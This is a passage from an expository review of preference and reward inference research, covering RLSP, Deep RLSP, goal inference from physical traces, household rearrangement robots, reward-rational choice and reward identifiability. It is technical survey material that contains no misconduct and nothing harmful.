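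The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied this assumption while keeping the actual length of time fixed. When the robot assumed too short a time, it became unsure of her reward, because one or two actions could serve many goals.

When the algorithm overestimated the horizon, meaning how long the person had been acting, it still tended to infer correctly what it should avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it did worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. In the battery world, a horizon of 100 steps implied that Alice had waited until step 98 to put the battery in, which hardly any reward function would explain. When the horizon was badly wrong, performance fell to roughly what the stated reward would have achieved alone.

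### What the robot must already know

Shah and Krasheninnikov warned that RLSP relies heavily on the robot having an accurate model of how the world works. A small error in that model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. If the model doesn't include the fact that dust settles by itself, the robot will infer that someone made the vase dusty on purpose, and may try to keep it dusty.

The list of features matters just as much. If the reward could be any function of the state, it could give 1 point to exactly the observed state and 0 to every other state. That reward would explain the observation very well but be useless for inferring what Alice wants.

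RLSP also assumes that Alice had finished. If she is painting her living room and has piled the furniture in the middle under a sheet, a robot that assumes she has finished will infer that she likes it there. A robot can also misread what people haven't got round to doing. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah et al., 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so its state is poor evidence of how clean he would like it to be.

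They also pointed out that many people shape any real environment at once, each limited by what the others do, while RLSP assumes only one person. In a shared flat, for example, the vase may be intact because one careful person keeps moving it out of the way.

Some preferences leave no trace in the environment because nobody had to act on them. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, and it does, but they did not put it there. Shah and colleagues noted that RLSP would therefore not infer this preference. They considered this a minor problem for household robots, which are unlikely to be able to remove the oxygen, but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

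### From gridworlds to simulated bodies

The original algorithm sums over all possible pasts exactly, which is feasible only in a small gridworld. Lindner and colleagues replaced the sum with samples in a version called Deep RLSP. They trained one neural network to predict which action led to a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. The algorithm alternates between these inverse models to step backwards from the observed state and construct a plausible past.

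To update the reward, the algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state, then forwards from the starting points it reached, and compares the features of the two sets of trajectories. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward trajectories contain an intact vase because they must end in the observed state, where the vase is intact, but in the forward trajectories the simulated Alice breaks it. This difference lowers the reward for broken vases.

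Deep RLSP also learns its features. The observed state contains far too little information for this, so Lindner and colleagues trained an encoder mainly on random movements in the same environment. The encoder is a network that learns to compress each state into a short list of numbers, from which a second network can reconstruct the state. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers.

They tested Deep RLSP in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP only one or more states from that policy's behaviour. One comparison method, AverageFeatures, ignored the past and rewarded the agent for staying similar to the observed state. Another, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also received an action and the state that followed. The table shows the average true reward over three runs, from a single state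 or, for GAIL, a single transition.

| Task | Policy trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

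Deep RLSP did better on both cheetah tasks with ten states, scoring 6,917 and 7,917, and it scored 2,998 on the version of the hopper task that penalized falling. Using fifty states did not improve these results further. Its low scores on the other version of the hopper task are partly due to the scoring. Deep RLSP made the hopper hop and fall over, which ended the run, while GAIL's hopper earned more by standing still or toppling slowly.

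The running scores are weak evidence that simulating the past helps, because AverageFeatures scored higher from one state without simulating it. A snapshot of a running cheetah includes the speed of its joints, so an agent can do fairly well by trying to stay in similar states. Balancing the pendulum did require more than similarity, but the average score of 303 had a standard error of 299. With only three runs, one must have scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing.

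The better evidence comes from two unusual skills, which Lindner and colleagues judged by watching the results. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell. AverageFeatures produced nothing like the original behavior. Jumping was harder to learn. Deep RLSP hopped erratically when given one state, jumped slightly higher with ten, and matched the original fairly closely with fifty. Lindner and colleagues suggested that low joint speeds make a balancing pose distinctive, while a cheetah in mid-air could be doing many kinds of jump.

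They struggled to train the inverse models well enough, and errors built up so quickly that they simulated at most ten steps into the past. They also found that the original gridworlds needed hand-written features, because nothing in the data marked a particular door as important. In all the MuJoCo experiments, the observed states came from another program's behaviour, not a person's.

### How people read physical traces

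Psychologists have tested whether people reconstruct the past in a similar way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 participants pictures of 23 small rooms. Each room was a seven-by-seven grid with three possible goals in the corners, up to three doors, sometimes a few walls, and one pile of cookie crumbs. Participants used sliders to rate how likely it was that the person who dropped the crumbs had come in through each door and was heading for each goal.

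The researchers' model simulates efficient walks between each door and each goal. It assumes that the walker was equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on the way, so a pile on a given square is twice as probable if the walker took a four-square path through it as if they took an eight-square path through it.

The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings at $r = 0.94$, where 1 is a perfect linear match, and they matched both the answers people favoured and how uncertain people were. A simpler model that used surface cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, reached only 0.49, even though the researchers fitted it to participants' answers.

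In a second experiment, 160 participants also saw which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. Their judgments correlated at 0.91 with predictions from Bayes' rule that combined this record with the crumbs. Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings, which suggests that people reconstruct a route when they infer a goal.

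The fit was worse when participants saw two piles of crumbs and had to judge whether one or two people had been there. Across 15 rooms, the correlation was 0.76 (95% CI 0.43 to 0.91). Participants had particular trouble when one answer was only somewhat more likely than the other.

Nobody had walked through these rooms. The researchers told participants that each person went directly to one goal and that all doors were equally likely. The correlations therefore measure how closely people's inferences match the model's, and they can't show how often either would be right about a real person.

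The model also contains very little psychology. It assumes that people take efficient routes and drop crumbs as they walk, but it doesn't represent their beliefs or feelings. So a system that can plan routes may need only a small model of human behavior to infer simple goals from physical traces.

Having the right knowledge may still not be enough to infer what left a trace. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite research on vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators but don't infer from fresh python tracks that a python is nearby. They didn't make this inference even after seeing a python make such tracks. A possible explanation is that the monkeys can reason about animals and about physical objects but can't combine the two.

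Simulating possible walks to infer a goal can be very slow, because most walks never pass the observed spot. Lopez-Brau and colleagues' approach needed more than 300,000 simulated walks for each goal in a small grid. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, got comparable results with ten. They borrowed a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera instead of following every ray from every lamp. Their algorithm starts at the observed state and extends possible paths into the past and future, so every sampled path includes that state.

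Unlike RLSP, the algorithm also considers pasts of any length and allows for a person who has not yet reached her goal. In one test, a fire alarm had interrupted someone spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the observer had to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched. Across this and other tasks, the algorithm's answers correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 participants.

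An efficient design reveals less about its maker than an inefficient one, because anyone might arrive at the efficient design independently. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which children and adults saw two people build the same thing. Participants suspected copying more when the design was inefficient.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner also note that people leave some traces deliberately. Someone who puts a small object on a chair to claim the seat expects others to work out why it is there. A robot that tidies the object away as clutter has failed to infer that the seat is taken.

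### Robots that learn from arranged rooms

A real kitchen has far more possible goals than three corners, and people disagree about where things belong. In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used a vision-and-language model trained on internet data to predict how people would like a table set. They estimated that half of its predictions would be acceptable to at least 20% of people. Acceptance by 20% is a low bar, which shows how much tastes differ even over something as conventional as a table setting.

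Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected arrangements from 72 people. Each person sorted six sets of household objects into one pictured environment, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. They then removed objects from one arrangement and tested how well several systems could return them to where that person had placed them. A system could use the person's five other arrangements, the objects still on the shelves, or both.

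ContextSortLM uses an early version of GPT-4 to turn the earlier arrangements into a structured list of habits, then places the new objects to fit both the list and the current shelves. It chose the same surface as the person for 59% of objects. A system that wrote the habits out as prose reached 53%, and one that used only a single earlier arrangement reached 44%. ConSOR, which looked only at the current shelves, reached 37%, and 31% in kinds of environment missing from its training data. ConSOR's setting is the closest to RLSP's, where the robot sees only one state.

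These systems also differ in design, so the gaps in their performance don't measure the value of each source of evidence. The three best all used a language model that had never been trained on these arrangements, yet they beat specialised systems that had. Ramachandruni and Chernova attributed this to the common sense that language models acquire in their general training. A language model can already predict where people tend to keep peanut butter, so it needs only a few observations to adjust for one person.

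The errors fit this explanation. On sparsely filled shelves, every system was better at deciding which objects belong together than at choosing the right shelf. People largely agree about which objects are similar, so general knowledge helps with grouping, but the choice between two identical shelves depends on the individual.

An exact match may be too strict a test, though, because people are not consistent either. One person in the study put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times but preferred to keep it next to the bread. A model with a fixed $\beta$ would treat the variation as error, although she may have been happy with either shelf.

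The researchers also asked 108 people to judge 36 examples on which four of the systems disagreed. In environments with several kinds of surface, 61% of raters considered ContextSortLM's arrangement a perfect match for the person's preferences, compared with around 40% where all the surfaces were alike. In one group of environments, 27% of raters thought that none of the four systems had got it right, and some said they couldn't tell what the person wanted. ContextSortLM was also easily misled by accidents, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge.

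Watching people act provides more information than looking at the result. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could infer any of 290 household preferences from a few demonstrations. Some of these preferences concerned the order of steps, which a finished room often can't reveal. Agents that put a preference into words could apply it in unfamiliar rooms, while those that imitated the behaviour directly did not generalise beyond the rooms where they had learned it.

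A robot needs to know why people arranged objects as they did to apply their preferences somewhere new. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, proposed four reasons for putting an object in a particular spot: it fits well there, it is easy to reach there, it is near things that people use with it, or most people would look for it there. They had 63 participants arrange virtual kitchens and living rooms and then rate statements about their choices, such as whether they had considered how often they used each item. When a planner weighted the four reasons as participants did, it produced arrangements close to theirs.

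The questionnaire supplied information that might not have been evident from the rooms alone. A mug beside the kettle could be there for any of the four reasons. If its owner moves to a kitchen where the kettle stands on a high shelf, a robot that has seen only the old kitchen can't infer whether to put the mug beside the kettle or within her reach.

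## What does the choice of a task reveal?

A designer who picks a task gives the same kind of evidence about her goals as one who writes a reward function or presses an off switch, because in each case she chooses one option over others. Jeon and colleagues call their general account of such choices reward-rational choice. It uses a grounding function to translate each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function scores trajectories and can't directly score a sentence or a button press.

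### One formula for many acts

With $\psi$ as the grounding function and $\xi$ as a trajectory, the Boltzmann rule becomes

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The value of an option is now the average reward of the behaviour it stands for. Three acts fit the formula as follows:

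| Act | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every route the person could have shown | that route |
| Instruction | every instruction she could have given | all routes consistent with it, equally likely |
| Switching off | press the switch or leave it alone | stop here for good, or carry on as planned |

A person who demonstrates a route implicitly rejects all the others, even if nobody listed them. Instructions work similarly. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The robot can consider what else the person could have said and infer that she wants it to go somewhere.

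In the off-switch case, the robot from the lawn example is about to cross the grass when its designer switches it off. Stopping is worth 0 to her. Crossing is worth −3 if she minds about the grass and 5 if she doesn't. With $\beta$ at 0.55, she presses the switch with probability 0.84 if she minds and 0.06 if she doesn't, so a robot that started at 50/50 should now be 93% sure that she minds.

The grounding function can itself require a model of the human. People tend to praise or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, which the robot may never have seen.

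The approach is still in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings, corrections and comparisons.

### Choosing how to give feedback

When a robot accepts several kinds of feedback, the person also chooses which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and propose using it as evidence. Someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct its route, for example. They model the choice of feedback type $i$ with a second Boltzmann rule:

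$$P(i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_0 V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_0 V_j)}$$

Here $V_i$ is the average true reward of the behaviour that type $i$ would produce, and $\beta_0$ is how reliably she chooses between types. The robot multiplies this probability by the probability of her choice within that type.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10 points, and its route crosses three squares of lava. The person can switch the robot off or push it onto a route with only one lava square. She dislikes lava either mildly, at 4 points per square, or strongly, at 12.

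| | Robot carries on | She pushes it onto the other route | She switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dislike | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Strong dislike | −26 | −2 | 0 |

She switches the robot off. If the robot compares this only with being left to carry on, it learns little, because she would probably have stopped it whether her dislike was strong or mild. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability of strong dislike rises from 0.5 to 0.53. But someone with a mild dislike would probably have pushed the robot onto the other route. If the robot takes this into account, with $\beta_0$ at 0.5, the probability rises to 0.95.

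Jeon and colleagues tested meta-choice, the person's choice of feedback type, in a gridworld with a goal and some lava. A simulated person could either switch the robot off or correct its route. In one layout every correction led through lava, so switching off was best. A robot that considered the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad than one that ignored it. In another layout a correction was best, and the robot that considered the meta-choice learned more about the importance of reaching the goal, because the person could have switched it off but chose to correct it. Considering the meta-choice also reduced regret in new environments. The advantage grew with $\beta_0$ and vanished at zero, where the person picks a feedback type at random.

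Jeon and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot assumes the wrong $\beta_0$, using values from 0 to 10 and averaging over 50 randomly sampled reward functions. When the person's true $\beta_0$ was 2.5, 5 or 7.5, the error hardly affected the robot's beliefs. When it was 0, the robot's beliefs were badly distorted and its regret was high. In the lava example, if someone pressed the off switch only because it was the nearest button, the evidence would justify a belief of only 0.53, but the robot would conclude 0.95. They suggested ignoring the meta-choice of people who seem bad at picking feedback types.

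The simulated people in these experiments chose by the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, so the results can't show whether real people choose that way. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing this by having 99 people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth −2. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three that the guide couldn't.

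Almost all the guides used both instructions and descriptions, but they favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for those who would visit more. An instruction is therefore evidence that the guide was thinking only about the mushrooms in view, so a listener should be careful about applying it to other patches.

Sumers and colleagues wrote a program that used this evidence to infer both how far ahead the guide was thinking and what each feature of a mushroom was worth. After learning from the guides' 2,772 messages, it earned an average of 0.94 points per choice in unseen patches, compared with 0.79 for a program that took the messages literally. Programs that assumed the guide was thinking about a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the improvement came from instructions. The guides picked their messages from drop-down menus and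 had learned the mushrooms' values from the researchers, but they chose for themselves whether to instruct or describe.

A robot can also choose which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better for later refinement. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that demonstrations are more informative when people are highly reliable, and comparisons are more informative when people are less reliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that changing the type as people tire may be worthwhile. The robot then learns more from each answer, but it loses the evidence from the meta-choice because it made that choice itself.

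### A designer who picks proteins

The same analysis applies to task choice, where the options are the tasks a designer could have set. The grounding function is harder to specify. When a robot can cross a lawn or go round it, the designer cares about the difference in behaviour. But a system that predicts protein shapes behaves much the same way for either of two proteins, and the designer's preference between them depends on what she will do with the predictions.

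This extension requires only a simple calculation, but researchers have tested it far less than inference from rewards or from the state of an environment. Apart from recent experiments on what language models infer from their training tasks, the closest evidence comes from studies of instructions and questions.

Suppose a system receives only protein-structure tasks, in which it must predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A quarter of the available proteins are relevant to human disease. A designer with medical aims picks one of these 90% of the time, and an indifferent designer 25% of the time. The medical designer is therefore 27 times as likely to pick any given disease protein as any given other protein. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ at 1, a disease protein is worth about 3.3 points more to her.

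If the system starts at 50/50 and its first task is a disease protein, then

$$P(\text{medical} \mid \text{one pick}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} \approx 0.78$$

Each disease protein multiplies the odds of medical aims by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. Each other protein multiplies them by 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13. If eight of the first ten proteins bear on disease, the odds become

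$$3.6^8 \times 0.133^2 \approx 500$$

to 1, a probability of about 0.998. The first task removed about 0.25 bits of uncertainty, and the ten together removed about 0.98 bits.

The evidence is in the proportion of disease proteins across the tasks. None of the tasks mentions people, so someone who checked each one for such a reference would miss this evidence.

But the system can only make this inference if it knows which proteins are relevant to disease, and the sequences don't include that information. Without it, the system might notice that some kinds of sequence are unusually common, but it would have no reason to connect them with medicine. The calculation also considers only two kinds of designer. A designer who wants to cure diseases might pick the same proteins as one who wants to sell expensive drugs, and then no number of tasks would distinguish them.

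### Goals behind instructions and questions

People often ask for help with one step of a plan without mentioning the goal. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether observers could still work out the goal. In their gridworld, a human player wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot can help by fetching keys and unlocking doors.

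In one maze, the player can reach the green gem without help, the red gem is nearest a locked red door, and the yellow and blue gems are nearer a locked blue door. She asks the robot to unlock the blue door. She would not need to ask if she wanted the green gem, and she would have asked for the red door if she wanted the red gem. Before anyone had moved, participants therefore thought the yellow and blue gems were more likely to be her goal.

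Across 20 such cases, people who had read an instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51 before the first move, compared with 0.23 for people who had not. A model based on the Boltzmann rule gave it 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without. By the end, both groups of people gave it a probability above 0.9, because the players' movements had revealed the goal.

This is the closest parallel to task choice, since the request names a door or a key and the observer infers an unstated purpose. But the observers could see the whole maze and knew that the goal was one of four gems, which gave them a big advantage over a system that receives protein tasks. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, so the results don't show how much people's own requests would reveal.

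Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, gave this kind of inference to the robot assistant. In 30 problems of the same type, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the instruction and the player's movements. The average was 0.55 with the instruction alone and 0.31 with the movements alone. Human observers averaged 0.67. Assistants that followed the instructions literally took about one and a half times as long to get the player her gem. In one case she asked for one red key but needed two, and the assistant that inferred her goal brought both.

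Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to stop the assistant from treating its own actions as evidence about the player. If the assistant has been idle so far and assumes that its idleness was part of her plan, it will conclude that she wants a gem she can reach without help, and will remain idle.

Questions also reveal goals. A customer might ask for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. The literal answer is no, but a helpful barista offers the iced coffee. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) describes experiments in which people answered questions like this one. Across 30 such scenes, 52% of answers offered the alternative that best fitted the request, 10% listed everything available and 20% offered nothing.

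Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, asked 50 people to explain why offering the best alternative made sense. Participants mentioned the questioner's goals or wishes in 43% of the explanations, and features that mattered for those goals, such as a drink being cold and non-alcoholic, in another 20%. They appealed to general similarity between the options in only 21%. The researchers considered this mild support for the idea that people answer a question by first inferring why someone asked it. That inference takes a lot of background knowledge. A barista offering an alternative, for example, has to know what people usually want from an iced tea.

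### What strengthens or weakens the evidence

More tasks provide more evidence, but only if the designer chose them separately. If she took all ten proteins from one ready-made collection, they reflect one decision, and the system's estimate should stay closer to 0.78 than to 0.998.

Repeated choices and the way people word them can both help reveal what they want. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) collected 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one person had to get another to book the right flights. Asking for "the JetBlue flight" when she could have asked for "the expensive flight" suggests that a person cares more about the airline than the price. The researchers then tested how often a program could pick the person's best flight from three new ones. It was right 52.8% of the time using only which flights she had asked for, 57.8% using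 only her wording, and 59.1% using both.

The wording of people's requests helped most at the beginning, because people kept mentioning the same few strong preferences. The flights they asked for continued to provide new information about their other preferences. If tasks work the same way, rewriting them all in a standard form would remove some evidence about the designer, but her choice of tasks would still be informative.

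The system also needs to know which tasks the designer could have set. If 80% of the available proteins were related to disease, an indifferent designer would quite often pick eight disease-related proteins out of ten. If a medical designer still picked them 90% of the time, the probability of medical aims would fall to 0.39, below its value before the system saw any tasks. A system that sees only its own tasks can't tell whether 25% or 80% of the available proteins are related to disease, and a wrong guess can reverse its conclusion.

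Difficulty can have the same effect. A designer who starts with easy proteins is choosing only among those, and perhaps most of them happen to bear on disease. Jeon and colleagues noted that people may avoid a kind of feedback because it takes effort, and designers have similar reasons to prefer some tasks. A laboratory might train a system on proofs because a program can check them easily, in which case the choice reveals little about how much the laboratory values mathematics.

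The order of tasks is informative if the designer planned it, but it may reveal more about the learner than about the designer. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examined the order in which a teaching algorithm assigned driving tasks. The algorithm concentrated on skills the learner had not yet acquired, such as dealing with pedestrians. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), an automatic teacher looks for tasks on which the student's scores are changing, to prepare it for a final task. If a system trained this way happened to improve fastest on tasks about disease proteins, the teacher would keep assigning them whatever the designer wanted. The system would make the idle assistant's mistake if it took its own progress as evidence of the designer's goals.

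Work on such curricula provides little evidence about whether learners could infer anything from them. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) points out that curriculum learning research has focused on how the teacher should order the examples, and that the learners in this research don't reason about the teaching.

If a program picks the proteins at random, the choice of each task reveals nothing about the designer's aims. But a system may be able to detect that its tasks are not random. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a designer with medical aims having left the choice of proteins entirely to a random program. One disease protein then raises the probability of medical aims to 0.70 instead of 0.78. If eight out of ten proteins are disease proteins, the probability is still 0.996, because a random program would hardly ever pick so many.

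*Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. Somebody still has to write the program and decide what it can generate. Similarly, a designer sets the final task that an automatic teacher works towards.

Language models can also help select tasks. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to an agent that learns to pursue written goals in the game Craftax. The language model has to infer from the descriptions what the goals mean and how they relate. Because it learned from human writing, its choices could reflect what people tend to find important, even if no person picks any of the tasks.

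## How much can such evidence establish in principle?

Seeing more tasks won't help a system distinguish between goals that lead to the same choices, such as curing diseases and selling expensive drugs in the protein example. More data may also fail to help if the system misjudges how rational the designer is or what else she could have chosen, or if it doesn't consider the right goal.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

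In one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) noted that a reward function that gives every action the same number of points explains any behaviour, because no action is better than another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes their remedy as looking for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the trivial reward, but the researchers chose it themselves rather than deriving it from the data.

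Less trivial rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose the designer of the lawn robot gave it 3 extra points for stepping onto the grass and took 3 away for stepping off. The target is not on the grass, so every route to it would earn the same total as before, and the robot would behave identically on any such map. This is an example of potential shaping, which turns a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

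where action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The function $\Phi$ gives each state a number, here 3 on grass and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay, here 1.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains after unlimited data of various kinds. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into observations, and the intended use as another function $g$. The ambiguity is harmless if

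$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions, so that any two rewards the data can't distinguish would lead to the same result anyway.

A perfect planner's behaviour reveals only which actions are best, but a Boltzmann-rational person's also reveals how much better they are, because she makes worse mistakes less often. If she takes the path instead of the grass 90% of the time, an observer who knows her $\beta$ can calculate how many points the difference is worth to her. Similarly, unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the rewards of all possible steps if the comparisons are noisy, but leave at least the overall scale open if they are error-free. However, Skalse and colleagues warned that the noisy case depends on the mistakes following the Boltzmann formula exactly, and real people's rarely do.

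They also proved that if we can't distinguish two reward functions using some data, we can't distinguish them using anything computed from that data. So if a complete film of a room's owner would leave us unable to tell two reward functions apart, looking at the finished room won't help.

Most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best behaviour in the same environment. The exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes depend on chance, because the order of three outcomes doesn't determine whether a robot should gamble between the best and worst or accept the middle one.

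It is much harder to infer how a designer would value actions in a new environment. Suppose that crossing wet turf leaves a muddy print half the time. One designer loses 2 points for a muddy print and nothing for a clean crossing, while another loses 2 points for a clean crossing and nothing for a muddy print. Both lose 1 point per crossing on average, so they behave identically. In a dry summer the chance of mud falls to 10%, and the first designer now loses 0.2 points per crossing while the second loses 1.8. Other pairs of numbers that also average −1 in wet weather could give any average in summer. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, data that can't distinguish such rewards don't constrain the average reward of actions whose consequences differ in the new environment.

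This result is probably less serious than it sounds. The ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on the action's outcome. The result also ignores the prior, and few observers would consider a designer who hates clean crossings as likely as one who hates mud. Data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity too.

### A good planner or a perverse one

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the person turns her preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They supposed that the observer knows the person's policy $\pi$, which is exactly what she would do in every possible situation, and asked what he could then infer about her reward function.

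They split the person's policy $\pi$ into two parts. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each state, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair $(p, R)$ explains her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. A robot that wants to maximise the person's reward also has no safe way to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann drew on a result by Everitt and colleagues, that for any policy $\pi$ the robot itself might follow,

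$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi', R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}$ is regret. Whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

A natural response is that the planner in that proof is silly, and that a sensible observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest program that produces it. All of these pairs explain the same behaviour:

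| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise |
| A reasonable account of her skills and biases, $p$ | What she really wants, $R$ |
| The reverse of that account, $-p$ | The opposite of what she wants, $-R$ |

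Whatever the simplest pair is, running its planner on its reward produces $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the first three rows. Each of those rows is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair. The last row also produces $\pi$ because $-p$ does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so the two minus signs cancel. Adding the minus signs takes little code, so the last two rows are about equally simple. An observer who relies on simplicity alone therefore can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

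The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry. Its probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves them unchanged. In the lawn example, suppose the robot thinks the designer is equally likely to favour better options ($\beta = 0.55$) or worse ones ($\beta = -0.55$). A grass penalty then leaves the probability that she minds at 0.5. If the robot is 99% sure she favours better options, the probability rises to 0.89, just below the original 0.9.

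So the theorem is a problem only for an observer with no opinion about the sign of $\beta$. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some assumption of this kind is necessary. They call it a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is acting irrationally.

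Their claim that the reasonable pair is also *more* complex than the silly ones is weaker, and they label it a conjecture. A full account of human bias would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and thousands of years of work on the subject have produced no simple formula. This shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that anything simpler would produce the same behaviour. If people have something like goals and ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may well include both, and the silly pairs would have to contain that program too.

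The argument may also prove too much, because a similar argument applies to physics. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The events stay the same however a physicist divides the history between laws and starting conditions, but a robot that acts on someone's behalf has to separate her goals from her mistakes, since it should adopt only the goals.

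Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, its mirror image would be only slightly longer. It is unclear how much this difference would matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the theorem doesn't establish which of the two is longer, and their lengths might hardly differ in a programming language with equally short commands for "largest" and "smallest". Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but an observer could satisfy this requirement by using one silly pair in some states and another in the rest.

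Looking inside a person's head might show what they want. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, think from his manner that he has the better hand, and be letting him win to flatter him. The two rewards are opposites in this situation. If the program that controls Alice estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money, and if it estimates them from Bob's behaviour, she wants Bob. But the observer has to know which parts of the program stand for the cards and which stand for Bob, and he would need to solve the same problem for a brain.

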